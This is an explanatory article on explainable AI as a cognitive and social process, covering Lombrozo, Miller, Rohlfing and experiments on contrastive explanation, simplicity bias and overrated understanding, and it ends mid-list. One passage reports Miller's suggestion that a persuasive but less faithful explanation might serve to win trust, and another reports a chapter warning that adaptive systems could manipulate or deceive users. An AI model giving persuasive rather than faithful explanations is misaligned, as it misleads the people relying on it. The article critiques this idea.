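# Explanation as a Cognitive and Social Process: How People Come to Understand AI Behaviour

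## What counts as explaining an AI system's behaviour

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It typically deals with decisions that affect people who had no part in building the system. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives the examples of a loan applicant whom an automated credit-scoring system turns down and a patient who learns that a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. Such people want to know why the system produced that outcome, whether it was fair, and what they could change to get a different one. Researchers have built many techniques to answer these questions, including feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act add some legal pressure to explain decisions, although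 their requirements vary with the application.

Researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary. Zhong finds that some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and many use the two words as synonyms. The confusion arises partly because "explanation" can mean either a finished item, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of scores, or something people do, alone or together, in order to understand. Most technical work in XAI has aimed at the finished item. Treating explanation as a process means starting from the activity, which requires a few more terms.

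### The parties and the parts

The explainer is the person or system that gives the explanation. In the case of the rejected loan, this is the bank's software or a clerk reading from its screen. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation and, on the process view, helps shape it. Here that is the applicant. The explanandum is what they want to explain, the rejection. The explanans is what the explainer offers to explain it, perhaps a short credit history.

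A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict and reason about it. An applicant who thinks that credit scores depend on income alone will interpret "your credit history is short" differently from a former bank employee. In Zhong's schema, which builds on this point, an analyst interprets the evidence about a system through one framework of ideas and passes on a selected account, which the recipient then interprets through a different framework. The schema is conceptual and Zhong did not test it on anyone, but it is hard to dispute its consequence that the same display can leave two people with different beliefs about the same system.

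### Process and product

In *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2012) draws the central distinction between explanation as a product and explanation as a process. The product is a proposition or judgment, usually in words, that answers a spoken or unspoken request. The process is the mental activity that aims at such a product and may fail to reach one. A mechanic who spends an afternoon trying to work out why an engine stalls is explaining in this second sense, even if he never finds the cause. Philosophers have mostly theorised about the product, asking what relation must hold between an explanation and the thing it explains, while psychologists have run experiments on both.

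The distinction matters because the activity of explaining seems to have effects apart from the explanation it produces. An earlier review by Lombrozo, *The structure and function of explanations*, describes a training study in which Amsterlaw and Wellman asked children, most of them three years old, where a bear would look for an object that had been moved while the bear napped. Children of that age usually name the object's real location, missing that the bear holds a false belief. One group worked through 24 such problems in 12 sessions and had to explain the right answer to each. A comparison group saw as many problems and answers but explained only half of them, in fewer sessions. The children who explained every answer did better afterwards, and only they solved a kind of problem that the training had not included. The difference in sessions makes the result a little harder to interpret,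 but Lombrozo also cites studies of older learners in which explaining material to oneself worked better than feedback alone. Someone who receives a ready-made explanation gets the product without doing the explaining.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, took over Lombrozo's distinction and divided the process in two. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, thus has three parts:

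- The cognitive process is the reasoning by which someone identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them as the explanation. Miller describes it as abductive inference, which runs from a surprising observation back to a hypothesis that would account for it.
- The product is the explanation that this reasoning yields.
- The social process passes knowledge from explainer to explainee, generally through interaction. It usually aims to leave the explainee knowing enough to see why the event happened.

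A person can carry out Lombrozo's process alone. Miller's social process needs someone to explain and someone to receive the explanation, though one person can play both roles. Miller draws on the social psychologist Denis Hilton, who observed that the verb "to explain" takes three terms: "Someone explains something to someone." We give other people explanations, but not perceptions or categorisations.

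Miller therefore argues that extracting a chain of causes from a model and displaying it is causal attribution, which does not by itself amount to explanation. Many XAI researchers would find this claim uncomfortable. A person might build an explanation from the display, but for most AI models it is unreasonable to expect a layperson to do so. He adds that attribution is often the easiest part of explaining, because the causes are already represented in the model in a formal and accessible way. That is true of programs made of explicit rules but much less true of neural networks, which, as he says later in the survey, researchers must simplify before they have anything to present.

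### An image labelled "spider"

Miller illustrates the three parts with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. A small table of the body features of spiders, beetles, bees and flies represents what the program has learnt. For example, it lists spiders as having eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, and beetles as having six legs, two compound eyes and two wings. An explaining program called ExplAgent answers questions about the results.

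A person asks ExplAgent, an AI system, why image J has the label "spider" instead of "beetle". ExplAgent replies that the animal in the image has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. The person asks how it arrived at eight legs rather than six, and it answers that it counted them, highlighting all eight on the picture. The person then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it says that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the label isn't "octopus". ExplAgent answers that its only function is to classify arthropods.

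The cognitive process produced the first reply. In Miller's table, a spider differs from a beetle in its legs, the number and type of its eyes, and its wings, but the reply mentions only the legs. Some procedure had to pick that one difference out of four. The question had already limited which differences were relevant. If the person had asked about a bee instead of a beetle, the reply could also have mentioned the stinger.

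The product is the sentence about eight legs and six. A designer could print it under the image and stop there.

The designer would then lose the social process. Every later question grows out of an earlier reply, and the last one reveals that the person did not know the program considers only arthropods, which no inspection of the model could have shown. To continue the exchange, ExplAgent must remember what it has already said and may have to work out what the person has inferred from it. The person also reasons, testing each answer against what he or she knows about animals, so there is a cognitive process on both sides.

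Miller offers the dialogue as an idealised illustration, so it is not evidence that real entomologists would question a classifier this way. It also makes ExplAgent's task easy, because the model has five legible features and the agent can cite its entry for legs. An image classifier built on a neural network may have no such entry.

### Explaining, justifying and the everyday case

Suppose the classifier had relied on a web in the background of image J. The animal's eight legs would still be a good reason to call it a spider, but it would be false to say that the system used them to reach its label. Following Biran and Cotton, Miller says that a justification shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe the process that produced it. An explanation of the system's behaviour has to describe that process, and researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately it does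 so.

Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, persuading that person could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might then be better. He recognises that the two parties then have different goals, since the explainer wants trust and the explainee wants to understand. This is consistent with his definition, because he allows the social process to have goals other than understanding. Still, an applicant who asked for the cause and received a more persuasive explanation in its place did not get what she asked for, and she cannot easily find that out.

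Miller also distinguishes everyday explanations from scientific ones. Everyday explanations are about why a particular fact came about, such as an event, a property or a decision, while scientific explanations are about general relationships. He largely limits his survey to everyday explanations because the AI literature suggests that people lose trust in a system when they cannot make sense of particular things it did, not because they lack a general theory of it. He admits that the distinction is not strict. For example, when the person in the dialogue asks how ExplAgent knows that spiders have eight legs, the topic moves from one image to a generalisation about a class.

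A scientific explanation aims to be accurate and complete, but an everyday one can succeed while leaving out nearly everything, provided the listener comes away understanding more. *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, a philosophical paper, defines an explanation as "an apparently successful attempt to increase the understanding" of a phenomenon. By that definition, a full and correct description of a model is not an explanation if its reader understands no more than before. But the word "apparently" means that an attempt can count as an explanation even when people only feel that they have understood.

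### Where the process view came from

The view is older than the present wave of XAI. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs that gave expert advice mostly reasoned with hand-written rules, and from the medical program MYCIN onwards many of these expert systems let the user ask "How?" and "Why?". The answers, as Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes, were a by-product of the way the programs reasoned. They worked backwards from a conclusion they wanted to test to the facts that would support it. If MYCIN requested a fact and the user typed "Why?", it listed the goals it was still trying to settle. If the user asked "How?" about a conclusion, it printed its record of the deductions. (Gilbert filed these answers under "justification" and "rationale", although they record the actual reasoning and so fall on the other side of Biran and Cotton's line.)

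Programmers could produce such explanations with almost no extra work, but the quality suffered. The text followed the layout of the knowledge base, whether or not that layout suited a reader. It reported arithmetic and repeated deductions, and it went into minute detail when the user wanted an overview. It also ignored what the user already knew. Engineers could use such a record to debug the rules because they already knew them, but other users would have needed the rules as well as the record. In 1980, Weiner tried to improve on this with BLAH, a system that kept a separate model of what the user presumably knew and left those items out of its answers.

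Gilbert went further, suggesting that user and system should negotiate an explanation through dialogue rather than have the system supply it ready-made. In the same year, Moore and Swartout (1989) began *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* by stating that explanation is an interactive process. They criticised the expert systems of the day for being unable to clear up misunderstandings or handle follow-up questions. Their own system recorded the goals, plans and assumptions behind each answer so that it could consult them if the user was still confused. In *Generating Interactive Explanations*, Cawsey (1991) built a program that let users interrupt an explanation and then resumed where it had stopped.

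Evidence that any of this helped people was thin. Miller reports that the evaluation of Cawsey's system was anecdotal, with a handful of people and no comparison. Gilbert noted that studies of people talking to each other found explanation throughout the conversation, whereas people talking to computers hardly ever seemed to ask for it. This was true even in experiments where a hidden human played the computer. Gilbert thought that users might not ask for explanations because they did not expect to get them.

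When XAI revived in the 2010s, it had largely dropped dialogue. Miller suspects this was because researchers now had to make sense of neural networks instead of rules, and interactive explanation, which pursues goals step by step, had come more naturally to people who built rule-based programs. The new field had also lost touch with research on how humans explain. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the 23 papers on the reading list of an XAI workshop. They excluded one, Lombrozo's chapter, because it was not about AI. Of the 17 they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on human explanation, and only one derived its method from such research. Fourteen of the 17 had a method to evaluate, and ten of those reported no evaluation with data from human behaviour. The sample is tiny, and they called it merely illustrative. They worried that AI researchers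 were building explanations for themselves. Miller tried to remedy this with a long survey, for which he went through more than 250 social-science publications.

Miller's definition still treats explanation as a transfer of knowledge from explainer to explainee. Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn University, and colleagues in linguistics, psychology and computer science objected in 2021 that this leaves the explainee too passive. They argued that the two parties construct the explanation together, and that even what is being explained can change as they talk. The research centre "Constructing Explainability" (TRR 318), which opened at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in July 2021, is named after this idea. The German Research Foundation granted it about 14 million euros for its first four years, according to Paderborn University's *Jointly developing explanations*.

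A second phase began in January 2026, with about the same funding for three and a half years. Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence* credits the first phase with showing that explanations work only if they take the recipient's perspective into account. This is a strong claim, and the press release cites no particular experiment to support it. The new phase concentrates on context, meaning the situation, the people involved and the knowledge they come to share as they talk. TRR 318 announced that two of its projects deal with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One studies how people use prompts to get explanations from these models. The other tries to adapt the models to detect what a user has understood so far and where they are still unsure.

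The most extensive statement of the approach is *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), an open-access book of 30 chapters that grew out of a 2023 meeting in Shonan, Japan. The book uses the term for systems that interact with users so that the explanation can adapt to them bit by bit. Rohlfing and colleagues say such a system should take account of the social roles in different contexts, build on what each partner contributes, and communicate through more than one channel, such as speech and images. Miller had argued that explanations by AI systems would have to be interactive in many scenarios, and Rohlfing and colleagues make interaction part of the definition. The book's last chapter discusses the danger that a system able to adapt its explanations to a person can use the same ability to manipulate or deceive them.

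## How a person works out why something happened

In Miller's cognitive process, a person finds causes, selects a few of them and evaluates the result. Explainers do the first two steps before they speak. Explainees do all three when nobody offers them an explanation, and they still have to evaluate any explanation they are given. Most experiments on these steps used stories about things like car accidents and invented diseases, so applying their findings to AI involves some guesswork.

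Suppose a volunteer uploads a photograph of a yellow-and-black striped insect to Miller's imaginary arthropod classifier. She thinks it is a bee, but the program labels it "fly".

### From surprise to hypothesis

People tend to ask "why?" about things they find abnormal or unexpected. If the program had answered "bee", the volunteer would have gone on to the next photograph. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. On this view, a surprise is a sign that the model needs work. Miller infers that people should want fewer explanations as they get used to a system, and that a program which attaches one to every decision may distract them.

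The volunteer now has to think of something that would account for the label. This is abductive inference, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was the first to treat as a form of reasoning separate from deduction and induction. His schema runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would not be surprising.
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

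As a deduction this would be invalid, since something other than A might have led to C. Peirce therefore concludes only that A deserves suspicion. Here C is the label "fly", and the volunteer can think of two candidates for A:

- The animal is a fly with the colouring of a bee, as many hoverflies are, and the program read the picture correctly.
- The animal is a bee, but its hind wings lay under the front pair and it had drawn in its stinger, so the program registered two wings and no stinger.

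Either hypothesis would make the label unsurprising, so the schema rules out neither. In a later version by Josephson and Josephson, a hypothesis is probably true if it explains the data and no other hypothesis explains them as well. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation". Its weakness is that people can compare only the explanations they think of, so a volunteer who never thinks of hidden wings will settle on the hoverfly by default.

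Some hypotheses come to mind more easily than others. Cimpian and Salomon argue that people explaining something think first of its inherent features. People asked why they find spiders scary are more likely to mention the legs, which they can see, than their parents' fear of spiders. Yet people with arachnophobia are more likely to have relatives who share it. Similarly, someone puzzled by a classifier may think about the animal in the picture long before wondering who labelled the training images.

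People also test possible causes by imagining the event without them. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide and judged the outcome. They looked along the path a ball would have taken without the collision. The volunteer can similarly ask whether the program would have answered "bee" if the picture had clearly shown four wings.

### Comparing the fact with a foil

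The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner had in mind the "foil". In the volunteer's question, the fact is "fly" and the foil is "bee", even if she only says "Why a fly?"

Miller and colleagues use an everyday example to show how much the quality of an explanation depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Saying that Mr Jones opened the window "because he was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected him to leave it shut. It is useless if the questioner wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, because being hot would explain turning it on just as well. It also fails if the question was why he got up when Ms Smith was sitting closer to the window, since it doesn't explain why she stayed in her seat.

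The classifier works the same way. In Miller's table of features, a fly has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, two wings and no stinger. The right answer to "Why a fly?" depends on what the person expected:

- Rather than a bee: it has two wings, where a bee has four, and it has no stinger.
- Rather than a beetle: it has five eyes, where a beetle has two. The two animals match on everything else in the table.
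- Rather than a spider: it has six legs, where a spider has eight. Its wings and its eyes would also do.

"Because it has five eyes" fully answers someone who expected a beetle, but it doesn't answer the volunteer's question, because bees have five eyes too. The image, the model and the label are the same in all three cases.

Lipton turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. The rule makes explaining easier, because nobody has to know every cause of P. It also means that a full explanation of why things are flies and another of why things are bees don't answer the volunteer's question, because she would still have to find the difference herself.

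Some experimental evidence supports this. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe a set of robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers concentrated on those that set the categories apart. In user studies of applications that respond to their surroundings, Lim and Dey found that people often asked "Why not...?"

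Van Bouwel and Weber think that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and such questions call for an unbroken chain of causes. They also point out that a contrast can be between two times or between two objects, as when the volunteer asks why the program called this insect a fly but a similar one a bee.

People usually leave the foil unsaid, which is a problem for designers. Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help because, as Lipton showed, a full answer would then have to list all the causes. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default. A system that assesses the risk of glaucoma, for example, could explain a diagnosis by comparing the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. This default is sensible, but it is still a guess, and if it is wrong, the patient gets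 a true explanation that doesn't answer her question.

### Selecting one or two causes

A foil narrows down the possible causes, but usually not to a single one. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident. Hilton drew the story's causal chain and counted over 20 events and 30 causes, but people asked to explain such an accident name only one or two causes.

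People tend to explain an event by citing a cause that was abnormal. Hilton and Slugoski give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" seems a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although both were necessary for the explosion. Oxygen is present at every launch, and the listener already knows that. Hilton calls this backgrounding. People still accept that the oxygen was a cause, but they leave it out of the explanation. He distinguishes this from discounting, in which people come to doubt that something was a cause because they have learnt more in favour of a rival cause.

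In Kahneman and Tversky's story, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into a man's car and kills him. One group read that the man had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, the other that he had taken his normal route but left early. Both groups imagined being the man's relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Each group was more likely than the other to wish away the detail it had read about, whether the unusual route or the early departure. People asked to imagine being the teenager's relatives instead more often changed something the teenager had done. However, wishing an event away is not quite the same as naming it in answer to "why?"

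People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. In a story by Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi gets home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was delayed by his own decision to stop at a bar and by three events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo the stop at the bar, whatever the order of the four events. They were less willing to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him.

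Intentions and rules also affect how people explain an event. Hilton and colleagues told people about an accident on an icy road and varied how the water had got there. Participants rated a deliberate act as a better explanation than a careless one, and a careless act as better than a storm. People readily attribute intentions to machines too. Samland and Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. An assistant and a professor each take one, and then there are none left. Participants rated the professor's act as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant's, although both had done the same thing. Hilton concludes that in such settings people understand "cause" to mean something like "responsible".

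If the same habits apply to the striped insect, the volunteer may well decide that the program went wrong because she photographed the animal from above, since that was a human choice and she could have done otherwise. The program's dependence on counting wings is at least as much a cause of the label, but she might never mention it. People can therefore rank causes by how natural they seem and get a quite different order from a ranking by how much each contributed.

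### Judging an explanation

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people accept explanations that cohere with what they already believe and, other things being equal, prefer those that cite fewer causes and explain more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. They may have preferred it because it was simpler, or only because it was more probable, since one pregnancy is more likely than the other three causes occurring together if all four are about equally common.

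*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) used invented diseases to separate these two qualities of an explanation. Participants, who were students at an elite university, played doctors to an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, two others caused one symptom each, and nothing else caused either. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

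When people weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Another group chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92% picked the more common one. So people favour the simpler or more probable explanation when that is the only difference they know of between the options.

In the second experiment Lombrozo set them against each other. She told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, using eight sets of numbers with 18 students for each. In the most lopsided set, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, the chances are:

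- the single disease: 50/750, or about 7%
- both of the others: 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%

The pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, but 39% of the students still chose the single disease. Most students could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a similar problem afterwards, but those who solved it were not significantly less likely to prefer the simple answer.

Lombrozo compared the share of students who chose the single disease with the probability an ideal reasoner would have given it. The students responded to the frequencies about as strongly as they should have, but as though they had started out thinking the single disease four times as likely as the pair. When the odds were 1:2 against the single disease, for example, multiplying by four gives 2:1 in favour, or a probability of 67%, and 67% of the students chose it. The model describes the group, not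 individual students. Someone who always picked the more probable option would have switched to the pair as soon as the frequencies favoured it.

In a third experiment, 108 people saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, people who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that the choice distorted the estimate rather than the other way round, since the error appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable. If she is right, a person who settles on a simple explanation may then misremember the evidence against it.

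The preference for simple explanations varies with how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes a study of 544 adults. Their preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as with Treda. It was modest when two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed under another arrangement.

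The volunteer's problem has the same structure as Treda's. One cause, that the animal is a fly, explains both the two wings and the missing stinger. The other explanation is that the animal is a bee whose hind wings and stinger are both hidden. Suppose that 10% of the striped insects people upload are flies and 90% are bees, that half of the bee photographs hide the hind wings, and that 80% hide the stinger, independently of each other. Bees with both hidden then make up 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of uploads, so the complicated explanation is 3.6 times as likely as the simple one. If people gave the simple explanation the same fourfold head start here, they would split about evenly between the two.

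### Do causes satisfy people more than probabilities?

Miller sums up one of his main findings for XAI as "Probabilities probably don't matter", although he grants that truth and likelihood do. He means that the most likely explanation isn't always the best, and that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a cause.

The *Challenger* example supports the first claim, since the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals only a likely one. Lombrozo's results are more mixed. At odds of 2:3 against the single disease, 61% of people in her second experiment still chose it as the most satisfying explanation. In her last experiment, she told a new group how many aliens had each combination of diseases, and only 17% chose it. She asked another group, who weren't given these numbers, for the "most likely" explanation instead, and 46% chose the single disease. The numbers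 therefore made more difference than the wording of the question, and people seem to neglect probabilities mainly when they have to calculate them.

These experiments can't settle the second claim, because every option participants could choose was a cause. Miller argues for it with examples. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied with "most students got about 50%". Someone who asks why a ball from a bag is red won't be satisfied with "all the balls in the bag are red", because that doesn't explain how this ball came to be red. The examples are persuasive, but to test the claim, researchers would have to give people a cause, a statistic or both for the same event and ask how satisfied they were.

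The closest evidence in Miller's survey is a study by Prasada and Dillingham, which distinguished properties that a thing has because of its kind, such as a bee's stinger, from properties that are merely common among things of that kind. For instance, almost all domesticated queen bees have a painted mark, but only because a beekeeper put it there. Participants thought explanations of what something is were much better when they used the first sort of property. This fits the claim, though the study compared two sorts of property rather than a cause with a number.

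Miller's advice to prefer causes to statistics is harder to apply to trained classifiers, because some statistics about their training data are among the causes of their outputs. The red-ball example comes from Josephson and Josephson, who point out that "all the balls in the bag are red" does explain why a red ball came out of the bag, because the make-up of the bag is a cause of that event. A trained classifier resembles this second case. If nearly all the two-winged animals in its training images had the label "fly", that statistic is part of what caused it to label the next one "fly".

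### Overrating one's own understanding

A person can go through all these steps, feel satisfied and still be wrong about how much she understands. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People first learnt to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again.

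People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, possibly because people mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not to learn about radio waves.

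It is less clear why explaining lowers the ratings. People may discover gaps in what they know about zippers, but part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who were using AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. Coloured cells showed how far each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction from the average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.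 These numbers were Shapley values, a widely used form of feature attribution from game theory. Participants could also view more loan requests and test invented ones.

One group of 107 people worked alone online, and another of 40 had a moderator present by video. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points, with these averages:

| Point at which people rated themselves | Online | With moderator |
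|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions asking people to predict what the model would do. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learnt something, but not much. Nobody took the test without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the scores. The rise in self-rated understanding from 4.33 to 4.75, which a simpler user study might have reported as a success, did not last once people saw their results. The online group ended up rating their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations.

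Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show that they used abductive inference. Outliers prompted most of their reasoning. One participant decided that credit history alone determined the risk, then called up more loans and found a case that contradicted this. Others remembered fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature also mattered. Some assumed that a feature would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. Coherence, in Thagard's sense, worked against them here because they trusted their prior beliefs over what they saw the model do.

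*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the plausible prediction that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to find, since people may think they know whatever they can look up or get from an AI.

### Explaining to oneself

Explaining something can lower people's confidence, but it can also improve what they know, as it seems to have done for the children in the study of the napping bear. Chi and colleagues (1994) had eighth-grade students read a text about the human circulatory system and explain each sentence to themselves. These students understood the material better afterwards than students who had read the text twice. Explaining required them to connect each sentence with the others and with what they already knew, which rereading doesn't require. Miller reports that Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found people can gain even from trying and failing to explain something.

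Self-explanation can also cause errors, however. Williams and colleagues taught people to sort items into categories and asked one group to explain the categories and another to think aloud. The explainers did better on items that fitted the general pattern and worse on the exceptions. Explaining makes people look for a rule, which they may then apply too widely. This is a danger with a model like the one for loan defaults, where the effect of one feature can depend on another. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants found it hard to tell when to generalise from an outlier.

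Chromik and colleagues conclude that self-explanation corrects people's view of their own understanding only if they are willing to make the effort. Writing out how the model worked lowered the self-ratings of 48% of the moderated participants but only 25% of those online, and only the moderated group's average fell significantly. The moderated group spent 10.9 minutes on the task, while the online group spent 6.7. Time may not be the only reason the groups differed, because one was recruited from a university mailing list and the other from a crowd-work site.

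### Revising a mental model

Someone who uses an AI system for weeks gets many chances to correct an early mistake. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, describes people's mental models as partial and changing, built from the explanations they receive and what they infer while using the system. Recent studies give some idea of when these models improve.

Errors can change how people understand an AI system, and some errors do so more than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. We would expect this if surprise leads people to revise their understanding. But judging a system this way can mislead people, because tasks that are easy for us aren't necessarily easy for AI systems.

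How people respond to a chatbot's error also depends on the kind of error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people read about chatbots that had made a plain factual mistake, shown bias or made something up. They were more willing to use the chatbot again after the factual mistake than after either of the others. Their comments on the made-up answers were mostly about adjusting their trust and changing how they would rely on the system. People may not act on these stated intentions.

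*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tracked how people's ideas about a translation system's errors changed as they played a question-answering game with it. Fluent and intermediate speakers of the source language got steadily better, while people with only basic skills struggled. Everyone found incomplete output and garbled sounds easier to notice than errors about the topic. A transcription of the speech helped people form an accurate mental model. Highlighting the likely errors made them rely on the system too much, perhaps because they stopped checking the unhighlighted parts.

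People can be good at revising their ideas when they get quick feedback. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI systems. Over 144 attempts, the researchers counted 15 wrong conclusions that players had accepted, 11 of which the players later corrected. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its white end was enough and retracted the earlier explanation. In such a game, every click is a quick test. A rejected loan applicant sees only one decision, and can hardly apply again with a different number of dependents to test her theory.

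## Explaining machines by beliefs, goals and intentions

A rejected loan applicant may conclude that the bank's system "wanted" customers with longer credit histories, or "thought" she wouldn't repay. People routinely explain each other's behaviour in these terms. The psychologist Bertram Malle worked out how they do it, and researchers have since asked how far people explain machines the same way and whether doing so helps them.

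### Reasons, causes and background factors

Suppose a driver stops at a zebra crossing. In Malle's theory, the right kind of explanation depends on whether he meant to. If the car ran out of petrol, people simply cite that cause. If he stopped intentionally, they have three kinds of explanation to choose from:

- Reasons are the beliefs and desires that led him to stop. He wanted to let two pedestrians cross, and he thought they were about to step out.
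- The causal history of those reasons is the background that gave him such beliefs and desires. Perhaps he is a cautious man, or once had an accident at a crossing. He need not have had any of this in mind when he braked.
- Enabling factors explain how he managed to do what he intended. For example, he had good brakes.

Speakers can also choose whether to mention the mental state when they give a reason, as Thellman and de Graaf note in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. Someone who says "He stopped because the light was red" is still giving a reason and ascribing a belief to the driver, since a red light doesn't stop a driver who hasn't noticed it.

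A driver who stops has countless beliefs, most of which don't explain why he stopped. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) investigate the hypothesis that people prefer to ascribe beliefs that explain the behaviour well. If they do, working out what someone believes is itself abductive inference.

### "How come?" and "what for?"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why": "how come?", which is about the process that led to something, and "what for?", which is about its purpose. Miller repeats Dennett's example of planets and ball bearings, which are both round. Physics explains how planets became round, but they aren't round for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody designed them to roll.

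Someone who asks why a self-driving car stopped could be told how a camera image led the software to apply the brakes, or that the car stopped to let people cross. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, observe that explainable AI (XAI) systems usually give the first kind of answer and often leave out the purpose.

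Dennett also describes three stances that a person can take towards a complex system. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, which is the physical stance. They could also predict it from what the programmers designed the computer to do, which is the design stance. In practice, most opponents take the intentional stance. They treat the computer as something that wants to win and knows the rules, so they expect it to protect its queen. This works as long as the computer plays sensibly. If it crashes, the opponent has to consider its design or hardware instead.

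A "what for?" question doesn't always call for the intentional stance, since a ball bearing has a purpose but no desires. This makes the evidence on how people explain machines harder to interpret.

### Explaining robots and self-driving cars

In experiments published in 2019, de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain human and robot behaviour. People used the same explanatory tools for both, though at somewhat different rates. Stange and Kopp report in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that de Graaf and Malle therefore wanted designers to consider whether a robot's behaviour seems intentional, surprising and desirable.

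Gyevnar and colleagues made the comparison with cars. They produced 14 animated traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car in blue. In one scene, the blue car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. The researchers showed seven scenes to each of 54 people and told them where the blue car was going. Half of these people read that it was a "self-driving car" and the others read only "car". They then answered four questions about each scene:

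1. What did the car do?
2. Why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal?
3. How did the situation influence it?
4. What changes to the scene would make it act differently?

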